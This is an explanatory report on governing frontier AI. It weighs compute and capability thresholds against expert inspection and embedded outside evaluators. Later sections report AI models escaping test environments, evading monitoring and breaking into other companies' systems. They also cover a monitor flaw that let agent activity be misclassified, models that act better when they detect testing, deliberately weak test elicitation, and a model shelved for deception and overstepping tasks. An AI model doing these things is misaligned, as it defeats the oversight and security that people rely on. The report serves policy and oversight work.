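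Inspectors may also penalise schools for the pupils they take. Chantler-Hicks (2026) reported in *What can we learn from the first year of Ofsted report cards?* that schools with more disadvantaged pupils tended to get lower grades, based on more than 3,000 inspections. Those grades could be accurate, since schools in poor areas may find it harder to recruit good teachers. Or inspectors may be counting low attainment against schools that are doing well with the pupils they have. Ofsted's *The ‘achievement’ grade, attainment data and schools in challenging circumstances* warns that the early inspections don't represent all schools, because Ofsted visits weaker ones more often. That is a good reason for caution about national totals, but it doesn't explain why disadvantaged schools did worse among those inspected.

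An inspector can at least take account of a school's intake, but each allowance makes verdicts harder to compare. The *Independent wellbeing impact assessment of the revised Ofsted framework* describes this as a tension between national consistency and local context. It suggests that it is important to distinguish variation that makes verdicts more valid from variation that doesn't.

People may also reject a formula even when officials apply it to everyone in the same way, as happened in England in 2020. After the pandemic stopped exams, the regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had predicted. The model relied heavily on each school's past results and lowered about 39 per cent of the predictions. Ministers abandoned it within days. The model graded pupils rather than setting a threshold for intervening in schools, but the complaint was similar.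 A strong pupil at a historically weak school could lose a grade because of other people's results, and had no good way to challenge this as unfair.

### Whom the public trusts to oversee AI

Surveys about AI find that people doubt both companies and governments. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. More than half of the AI experts surveyed shared each doubt, so knowing more about the field does not seem to remove these doubts.

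Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, and in the median country 55 per cent of adults trusted their own government to regulate AI. Americans were almost evenly split on that question. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. A regulator trusted at home may therefore have little legitimacy abroad, which matters for companies that sell the same model in many countries.

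People who doubt the government's ability may still want it to oversee AI. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of about 3,500 people in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 88 per cent thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. Over three quarters wanted government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, to oversee safety. In an American survey by Gallup the same year, 72 per cent said independent experts should carry out safety tests. One reading is that people want specialists to judge safety, with politicians providing the authority.

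None of these surveys asked people to choose between inspection and a fixed threshold, and most respondents would have had little reason to think about that choice before. The surveys date from 2024 and 2025, when models were much weaker. They are better evidence that people don't want companies to judge themselves than they are of which alternative people would accept.

### The OpenAI dismissals

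A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge how a company treats its safety staff. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

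The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

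Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to protect secrets, including information that would help someone steal a model, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule for an admirable purpose. A company can also enforce a rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. To decide between these, someone would need to see the policies, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. As far as the public could see, OpenAI had made the accusation, investigated it and ruled on it. This gives outsiders little reason to accept the decision, though it may still be right.

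The dispute affects expert inspection more than thresholds. A compute threshold relies on records of chips and hours, whereas an inspector relies on staff who are willing to say that a test was rushed or a warning ignored. If staff believe they could lose their jobs for speaking openly, the inspector will hear less and may not realise it. A regulator could reduce this risk by giving staff a legal right to speak to it in confidence and by reviewing any dismissal that followed. It would also have to let companies punish real leaks, or companies would stop sharing secrets with their own safety teams. Contracts with outside evaluators raise similar difficulties.

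### What a right of appeal would look like

A developer could challenge different things under each design.

| | Fixed threshold | Expert inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for appeal | A wrong calculation, a faulty test or a model outside the rule's scope | A factual error, ignored evidence, bias or a conclusion that the evidence can't support |
| Who hears it | A technical body that repeats the measurement | A new panel that can see the evidence and change the verdict |
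| What an appeal can't settle | Whether the line is in the right place | Whether another reasonable expert might have been kinder |

Appeals against a threshold result are quick because the dispute is narrow. A company that thinks the threshold itself is foolish has to persuade the legislature, so the law should set a date for reviewing the threshold. Retests need a limit. In the earlier invented example, the ungamed metric misses an unsafe organisation 10 per cent of the time. If an unsafe developer could demand two more tests and keep the best result, and the errors were independent, its chance of passing would rise from 10 to about 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). The appeal body should count every result unless it finds a fault in a particular test.

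Appeals against expert judgement are harder to design. Durand Academy, a London school that Ofsted had put in special measures, went to court because Ofsted's complaints process did not let such schools challenge the substance of the verdict. The High Court ruled in 2017 that this was unfair. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2018, partly because Ofsted had already checked the verdict and let the school comment on the draft. A head teacher who thinks the inspectors are wrong will probably have less faith than a court in a check by the inspectors' colleagues.

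A complete rehearing would be fairer to the developer but riskier for everyone else. If only developers that fail inspection can appeal, and the new panel makes errors independently and at the same rates as the invented inspectors, the system works like the rule that requires two inspectors to object. It would wrongly penalise far fewer safe developers but let about half of the unsafe ones through. Letting staff or another public body appeal against a favourable verdict would restore some of the lost protection, as would asking the panel to look for specific errors in the first team's reasoning instead of starting again.

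The regulator must also decide whether its order applies during the appeal. Models change within months, so a developer that could release a model while it appealed might get its way by prolonging the appeal. In the invented example, about 34 per cent of the organisations that one inspector flags are unsafe, so keeping the order in force does less harm on average if a wrongful release during the appeal would be at least twice as damaging as a wrongful delay. A possible cyberweapon easily meets that condition, but a regulator that keeps its orders in force owes the developer a fast decision.

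## How numerical thresholds have worked for frontier AI

A developer that crosses a compute threshold in AI law mostly has to assess and report its own risks. Crossing the threshold does not by itself stop the developer from releasing a model. Developers set capability thresholds themselves and can revise them.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The threshold is ten times higher in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

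| Law | Threshold | What a developer above it must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; with annual revenue above $500 million, also publish and follow a safety framework |
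| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | With annual revenue above $500 million, publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents |

The European threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is unusually harmless for its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model after considering its abilities and how many people use it. California's law allows neither adjustment, so it doesn't cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, even if that model is very dangerous.

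Anyone who knows the size of a language model and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it processes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to process the text and four to work out how to correct the model. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is nearly four times the European threshold but less than half the American one.

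A model trained with less compute is not always weaker. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model so that only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters work on any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, about a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests in January 2025. Llama 3.1 did worse than R1 on most such tests, although its training had used more than ten times as much compute as V3's.

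Distillation weakens the link further. A developer uses a large model to write training material for a small one, which picks up some of the large model's abilities. If a large model with 500 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens for a small model with 30 billion, the writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 5 × 10²⁴ in total, and training the small model takes another 9 × 10²³. The European law counts both, but the sum is still only 5.9 × 10²⁴. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the bill it first passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

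In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it to do more of whatever earned a high score. The European and Californian laws both count this computation, but the simple formula no longer works because the total depends on how many attempts the model makes and how long they are. Reinforcement learning may also improve a model's programming far more than the same number of operations spent training on more text. A developer that keeps training a model this way may cross the threshold months after its first estimate.

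The laws do not count the computation a model uses when it runs. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. If its user lets it make 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, it needs 100,000 times as many operations and may solve problems it would otherwise fail, but its training compute stays the same. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. That figure is rough, but even a much smaller gap would mean a model could be more dangerous inside the company than outside it.

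A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, shortly before the European duties began. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, whereas California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

A developer could avoid these laws' duties by stopping a training run just below the threshold. There is little public evidence that any has, perhaps because complying costs so little compared with the run. Such avoidance would also be hard to detect. The spike at the pass mark in New York's exam scores was visible because thousands of pupils took each exam, but only a few companies train models anywhere near 10²⁶ FLOP.

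### What the companies' thresholds say

The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all cover biological and chemical weapons and the automation of AI research, which matters because a company whose models do its research could improve those models faster than anyone can check them. The table gives the thresholds for automated research in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

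| Company | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" if the model is like giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024; "critical" if it can fully automate research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | One level if AI has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates; another if it can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost |
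| Anthropic | Either the models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation |

These thresholds are less clear-cut than 10²⁵ FLOP. "A fifth of the time" and "doubled" are numbers, but somebody has to decide what counts as a generation of models or how fast progress would have been without AI. Google DeepMind therefore also sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed one for cyberattacks in 2025. The company judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level, but planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

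California now requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, though they can revise a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic complies with that law through a separate document, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily be illegal.

### How Anthropic's research threshold changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company downgraded this to a checkpoint and added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required staff to make a case that each model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that tests specified in advance might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and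 that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The company also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin, because the science of testing was too immature to determine its size.

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research and development threshold into two levels. The lower level was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress.

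The main tests for the lower level were programming and research tasks that would take a skilled person several hours. In one, a model had to speed up a small program for training language models, and Anthropic treated a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to four to eight hours of expert work. Claude Opus 4.5 sped the program up about 16-fold in November 2025. A model that fails such a test is probably not ready to replace a researcher, but one that passes easily may still be far from ready, because a researcher also has to choose the problem, notice when a result looks wrong and keep a project going for months.

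When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, it scored so high on most of the tests that they could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Anthropic's conclusion then rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's original review (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

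The sample size alone was a serious limit. If 16 randomly chosen researchers all say that a model cannot replace a junior colleague, the share of all researchers who think it can could still be as high as 17 per cent. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure opinions about the model, held by employees of the company that wants to release it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic had probably reached the right conclusion about Opus 4.6 on inadequate evidence, which gives less reassurance about the next model.

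The consequences of crossing a threshold changed in the same month. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old version as including a commitment to pause. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The worry is reasonable, and OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. But a threshold constrains a company much less if the company can set aside the consequences because of what its competitors do.

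### What doubling the rate of progress means

Anthropic reworded the research threshold in April 2026, after readers said the language was unclear, and revised it again in July. The July threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before that help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, is a substantial cause.

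The policy's example shows how demanding this is. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows threefold and better methods make each calculation three times as useful, so effective scale grows ninefold. To double the rate of progress, the company has to fit two such years into one, so effective scale must grow 81-fold (9²). If compute still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement in methods in a single year.

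Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so making them faster does not speed up discovery by the same amount. If labour and experiments matter equally, discovery speeds up with the square root of labour, so tripling its pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that the required increase in labour was four to nine times at the start and is perhaps ten times by now, because each new discovery is harder than the last. Anthropic's staff have informally reported that their own speed-up is about 12 times. The two figures are surprisingly close, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and METR's criticism of staff surveys also applies to these informal reports.

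This matters for any test based on productivity. An employee who gets twice as much done with a model may conclude that research is going twice as fast, but by this calculation the company would still be well short of the threshold.

The July revision also excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in research. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate as good ideas ran out, but AI brought it back to the old rate. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, even though AI has doubled the speed of research compared with what it would have been. It reasons that progress might continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of AI rapidly improving itself. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

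Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the updated threshold. The company held that its research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then its clearest tests no longer registered improvements.

In May, Anthropic had also rewritten its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web notes that the August report says the models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but the company wrote it while its models were approaching or passing the old threshold.

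In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to disregard a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous without having crossed one. If that is right, developers are already governing by judgement, and the main effect of a threshold is that they have to explain themselves when they depart from it.

### The threshold in November 2026

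On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using extensive internal data that the company had shown it. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast (range about 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

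A threshold of exactly 2 is hard to apply to a range that wide. The central estimate also depended on which models it included. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) put the speed-up at no less than 1.5 in late September and about 1.7 later. Adding models the company used internally but had not released raised the estimate to about 1.9. An outsider who could test only the public models would have had a much weaker case that progress was accelerating.

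Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company told investors the next day that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

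Zinner points out that both documents can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. The definition allows for this because it covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has seen. Still, no test result crossed a threshold between those two days, and people at the company decided that uncertain evidence was enough.

Crossing this threshold requires Anthropic to get an outside review if it removes important information from the public version of a risk report. Anthropic must also delay development if it cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, or that all competitors that will can make that case themselves. Because OpenAI and Google are close behind, Anthropic may never have the first kind of evidence.

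### Why ability is getting harder to measure

Anthropic's tests ran out partly because models improved so quickly. METR measures this improvement with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

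At that rate, if testers prepare tasks eight times as long as today's models can manage, models will be able to complete them after three doublings, or about 11 months. Each task would take a person 216 hours, more than five working weeks, and testers need several people to attempt each one to find out how long it takes. In the January 2026 version of METR's task set, testers had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

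Long tasks with checkable answers may also be the wrong thing to measure. A computer can check whether a program runs faster, but it cannot easily check whether a research idea was worth pursuing. METR included some tasks that are hard to check automatically, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models still lacked some of the judgement researchers need, but they came from staff opinions about a few tasks. As tests come closer to the ability that matters, they depend more on expert grading, which fixed thresholds were supposed to avoid.

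A randomised trial could replace some of this judgement. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for adjusting a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is better evidence than asking staff how much faster they feel. But it was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models, so it does not show how much either one helps compared with no AI. A company would also need many such trials, with different kinds of research, to estimate the effect on its overall progress.

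### Gaming AI tests

The clearest evidence of gaming in AI comes from public rankings, where companies want high scores. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 27 equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points above their true level on average. Meta also advertised the ranking of an experimental version tuned for conversation, but released a different one for download.

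Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training material, so the model can remember an answer instead of working it out. Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested for this in 2024 by writing more than 1,000 new questions in the style of a popular set of school mathematics problems. Several models did noticeably worse on the new questions, while the leading models of the day did about as well on both sets. This resembles the comparison of Kentucky's state test with a national one, except that Kentucky's teachers acted knowingly, while a developer can contaminate a test by accident when it collects text from the internet.

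Safety tests reverse the incentive, because a company that wants to release a model benefits if the model appears less capable. Contamination would then usually cause a false alarm, since a model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is. The easier way to game a danger threshold is to make little effort to bring out the model's abilities, and a developer might do this by giving it poor tools or stopping after a few attempts. Anthropic's first policy guarded against this by setting the amount of computing power for such work at 1 per cent, but the October 2024 revision replaced that figure with a general duty to match the effort a real attacker would make. The new duty is closer to what matters but harder for an outsider to check. Anthropic also warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

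None of this proves that developers have deliberately understated a dangerous ability. An outsider would struggle to tell deliberate understatement from haste, and the company usually holds the records that could show which it was.

### When a threshold changed a decision

Company thresholds have sometimes led developers to take demanding precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but acted because it could no longer rule that out. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

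In both cases people made the decision, but the threshold required staff to show that the model was safe enough without safeguards, which they couldn't do. Without the threshold, a manager could have asked for proof of danger before paying for safeguards.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over the model's behaviour more than its abilities. It had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

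OpenAI's 2025 framework set no numerical limit on how often a model could deceive people, and these public accounts of the decision do not mention one. The tests presumably produced scores, and the company may have had a private pass mark, but most likely people used the test results to decide how much deception was too much. A compute threshold could not have caught the problem, because a model that deceives its users may have taken the same amount of compute to train as one that does not.

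The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release after its own tests go badly, but weaker evidence that the standard was fixed. When OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had met the same standard or a different one. They would have known if OpenAI had published a pass mark, but its staff would then also have had a number to train towards.

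### The case for a cheap filter

Compute thresholds are most useful for quickly deciding which developers need attention. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $139 million, while a run at the European threshold costs about $14 million. A university laboratory can therefore be fairly sure that American state law does not cover its models, without hiring a lawyer or testing anything. A regulator can also check the compute a large developer reports against the developer's chips and electricity bills.

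A filter like this will catch some harmless models, which does little harm if they only face further testing. It will also miss some capable ones, as DeepSeek's R1 shows, and give no warning when it does.

Experts broadly accept this limited role. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked specialists from government, business, universities and civil society to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part in autumn 2024.

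| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
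| Compute thresholds should identify models that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts disagreed most about the statement that some thresholds should use training compute. On average, they were exactly neutral about whether exceeding a limit on estimated risk should automatically block a release, mainly because nobody could estimate the risk reliably. They therefore wanted thresholds that outsiders could check and governments could enforce, but were reluctant to base the final decision on a number alone.

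A public consultation with 45 participants produced similar arguments. Nineteen valued compute thresholds because they work before a company develops or releases a model, and 25 objected that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Twenty-six wanted to combine compute thresholds with other kinds of threshold, three thought compute thresholds were enough by themselves, and four strongly opposed them.

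Schuett and colleagues did not ask in their survey whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this omission may have implied that thresholds were. The survey also predates most of the evidence about saturated tests and automated research, so experts might now have less faith in capability thresholds.

People in the private sector were less keen on compute thresholds as a filter, averaging −0.17 compared with 0.79 for everyone else. They also agreed less strongly that a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 compared with 1.33). Companies may know better than outsiders how poorly compute tracks danger, or they may dislike rules that apply to them. The published averages are consistent with just 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others, so the gap may come from a small part of the sample.

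## How expert assessment inside AI developers has worked

METR worked inside Anthropic to assess how fast the company's research was moving, which would have been very unusual a year earlier. Until 2026, outside experts mostly tested models that were nearly ready for release. They sent each model questions over the internet, recorded what it could do and gave the developer their results. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science of testing models was too young to certify one as safe. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the American think tank IAPS, adds that independent evaluators lacked the time and access to test models rigorously.

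### Why testing a finished model came to look too narrow

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, gives three objections to testing only a model's final version. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put the rate of such awareness at 1 to 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent in later experimental models. Hobbhahn runs Apollo, which gains work if developers accept Apollo's argument.

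In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a set-up mistake connected the models to the internet. A similar case at Meta came to light in August. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research group GovAI, uses these incidents to argue for outside scrutiny of how developers use their own models. A test just before release would have come too late and would have examined the model rather than the faulty containment.

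In March, METR found a weakness in the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system and found that changing a single setting made it misclassify an agent's activity, so Anthropic became much less likely to check that activity. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. No compute or capability threshold would have detected the problem, because a wrong setting changes neither a model's training compute nor its abilities.

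The developers' own staff had the access needed to find these weaknesses but missed them. Outsiders may do better because they have no launch date to meet, or because they notice problems that staff overlook after long work on the same system.

### What the companies agreed to

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. Anthropic wanted to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

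OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators: Apollo; METR; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside them. Apollo and Transluce published their own terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of METR's and Goodfire's work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

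| Evaluator | Access | Scope and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff, with company equipment and workspace | Continuing assessments of risk | Its own reports; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions of sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, monitoring records and some staff | Six people for four months, on whether models secretly work against their developer | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
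| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model from one training run, with transcripts and monitoring records | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, probably followed by a test of its monitoring | Its own findings, subject to redaction and delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, with selected internal tests | Six weeks from early December, on how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
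| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, through Goodfire's own software | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Lessons as the work progresses |

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of research speed, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI will cover its computing, devices and workspace. Free computing is less tempting than a fee, but an evaluator may be unable to finish its work without it.

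Goodfire looks less like an inspector because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee has authority over the company and will receive the unredacted report, even if the public doesn't. But Transluce can't order OpenAI to change anything, and the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment.

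Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, all four evaluators at the company can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already asked for time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that wouldn't help attackers.

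### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), published two days after the November announcement, reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. In it, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

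OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this work, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees. But an employee with a complaint about a manager may not want an evaluator to ask the company for permission to speak to them. The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October, whatever the reason for it, is unlikely to have made such employees more willing to speak.

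Transluce agrees with the critics' main point, writing that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz also agrees, but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. The programme does increase scrutiny, but it provides less than Altman promised.

More than 100 people, many of them from evaluation organisations, had signed a public letter in September on what such arrangements need. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

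- Evaluators are independent. The developer does not own or govern them, they have no other significant business with it, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Each developer takes in several evaluators with different expertise and lets them publish where their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators can describe their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the board without a filter. Redactions have a time limit and protect only such things as trade secrets, privacy and security.
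- The developer can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, through lawsuits for example, and their funding survives such conclusions.
- Access matches that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

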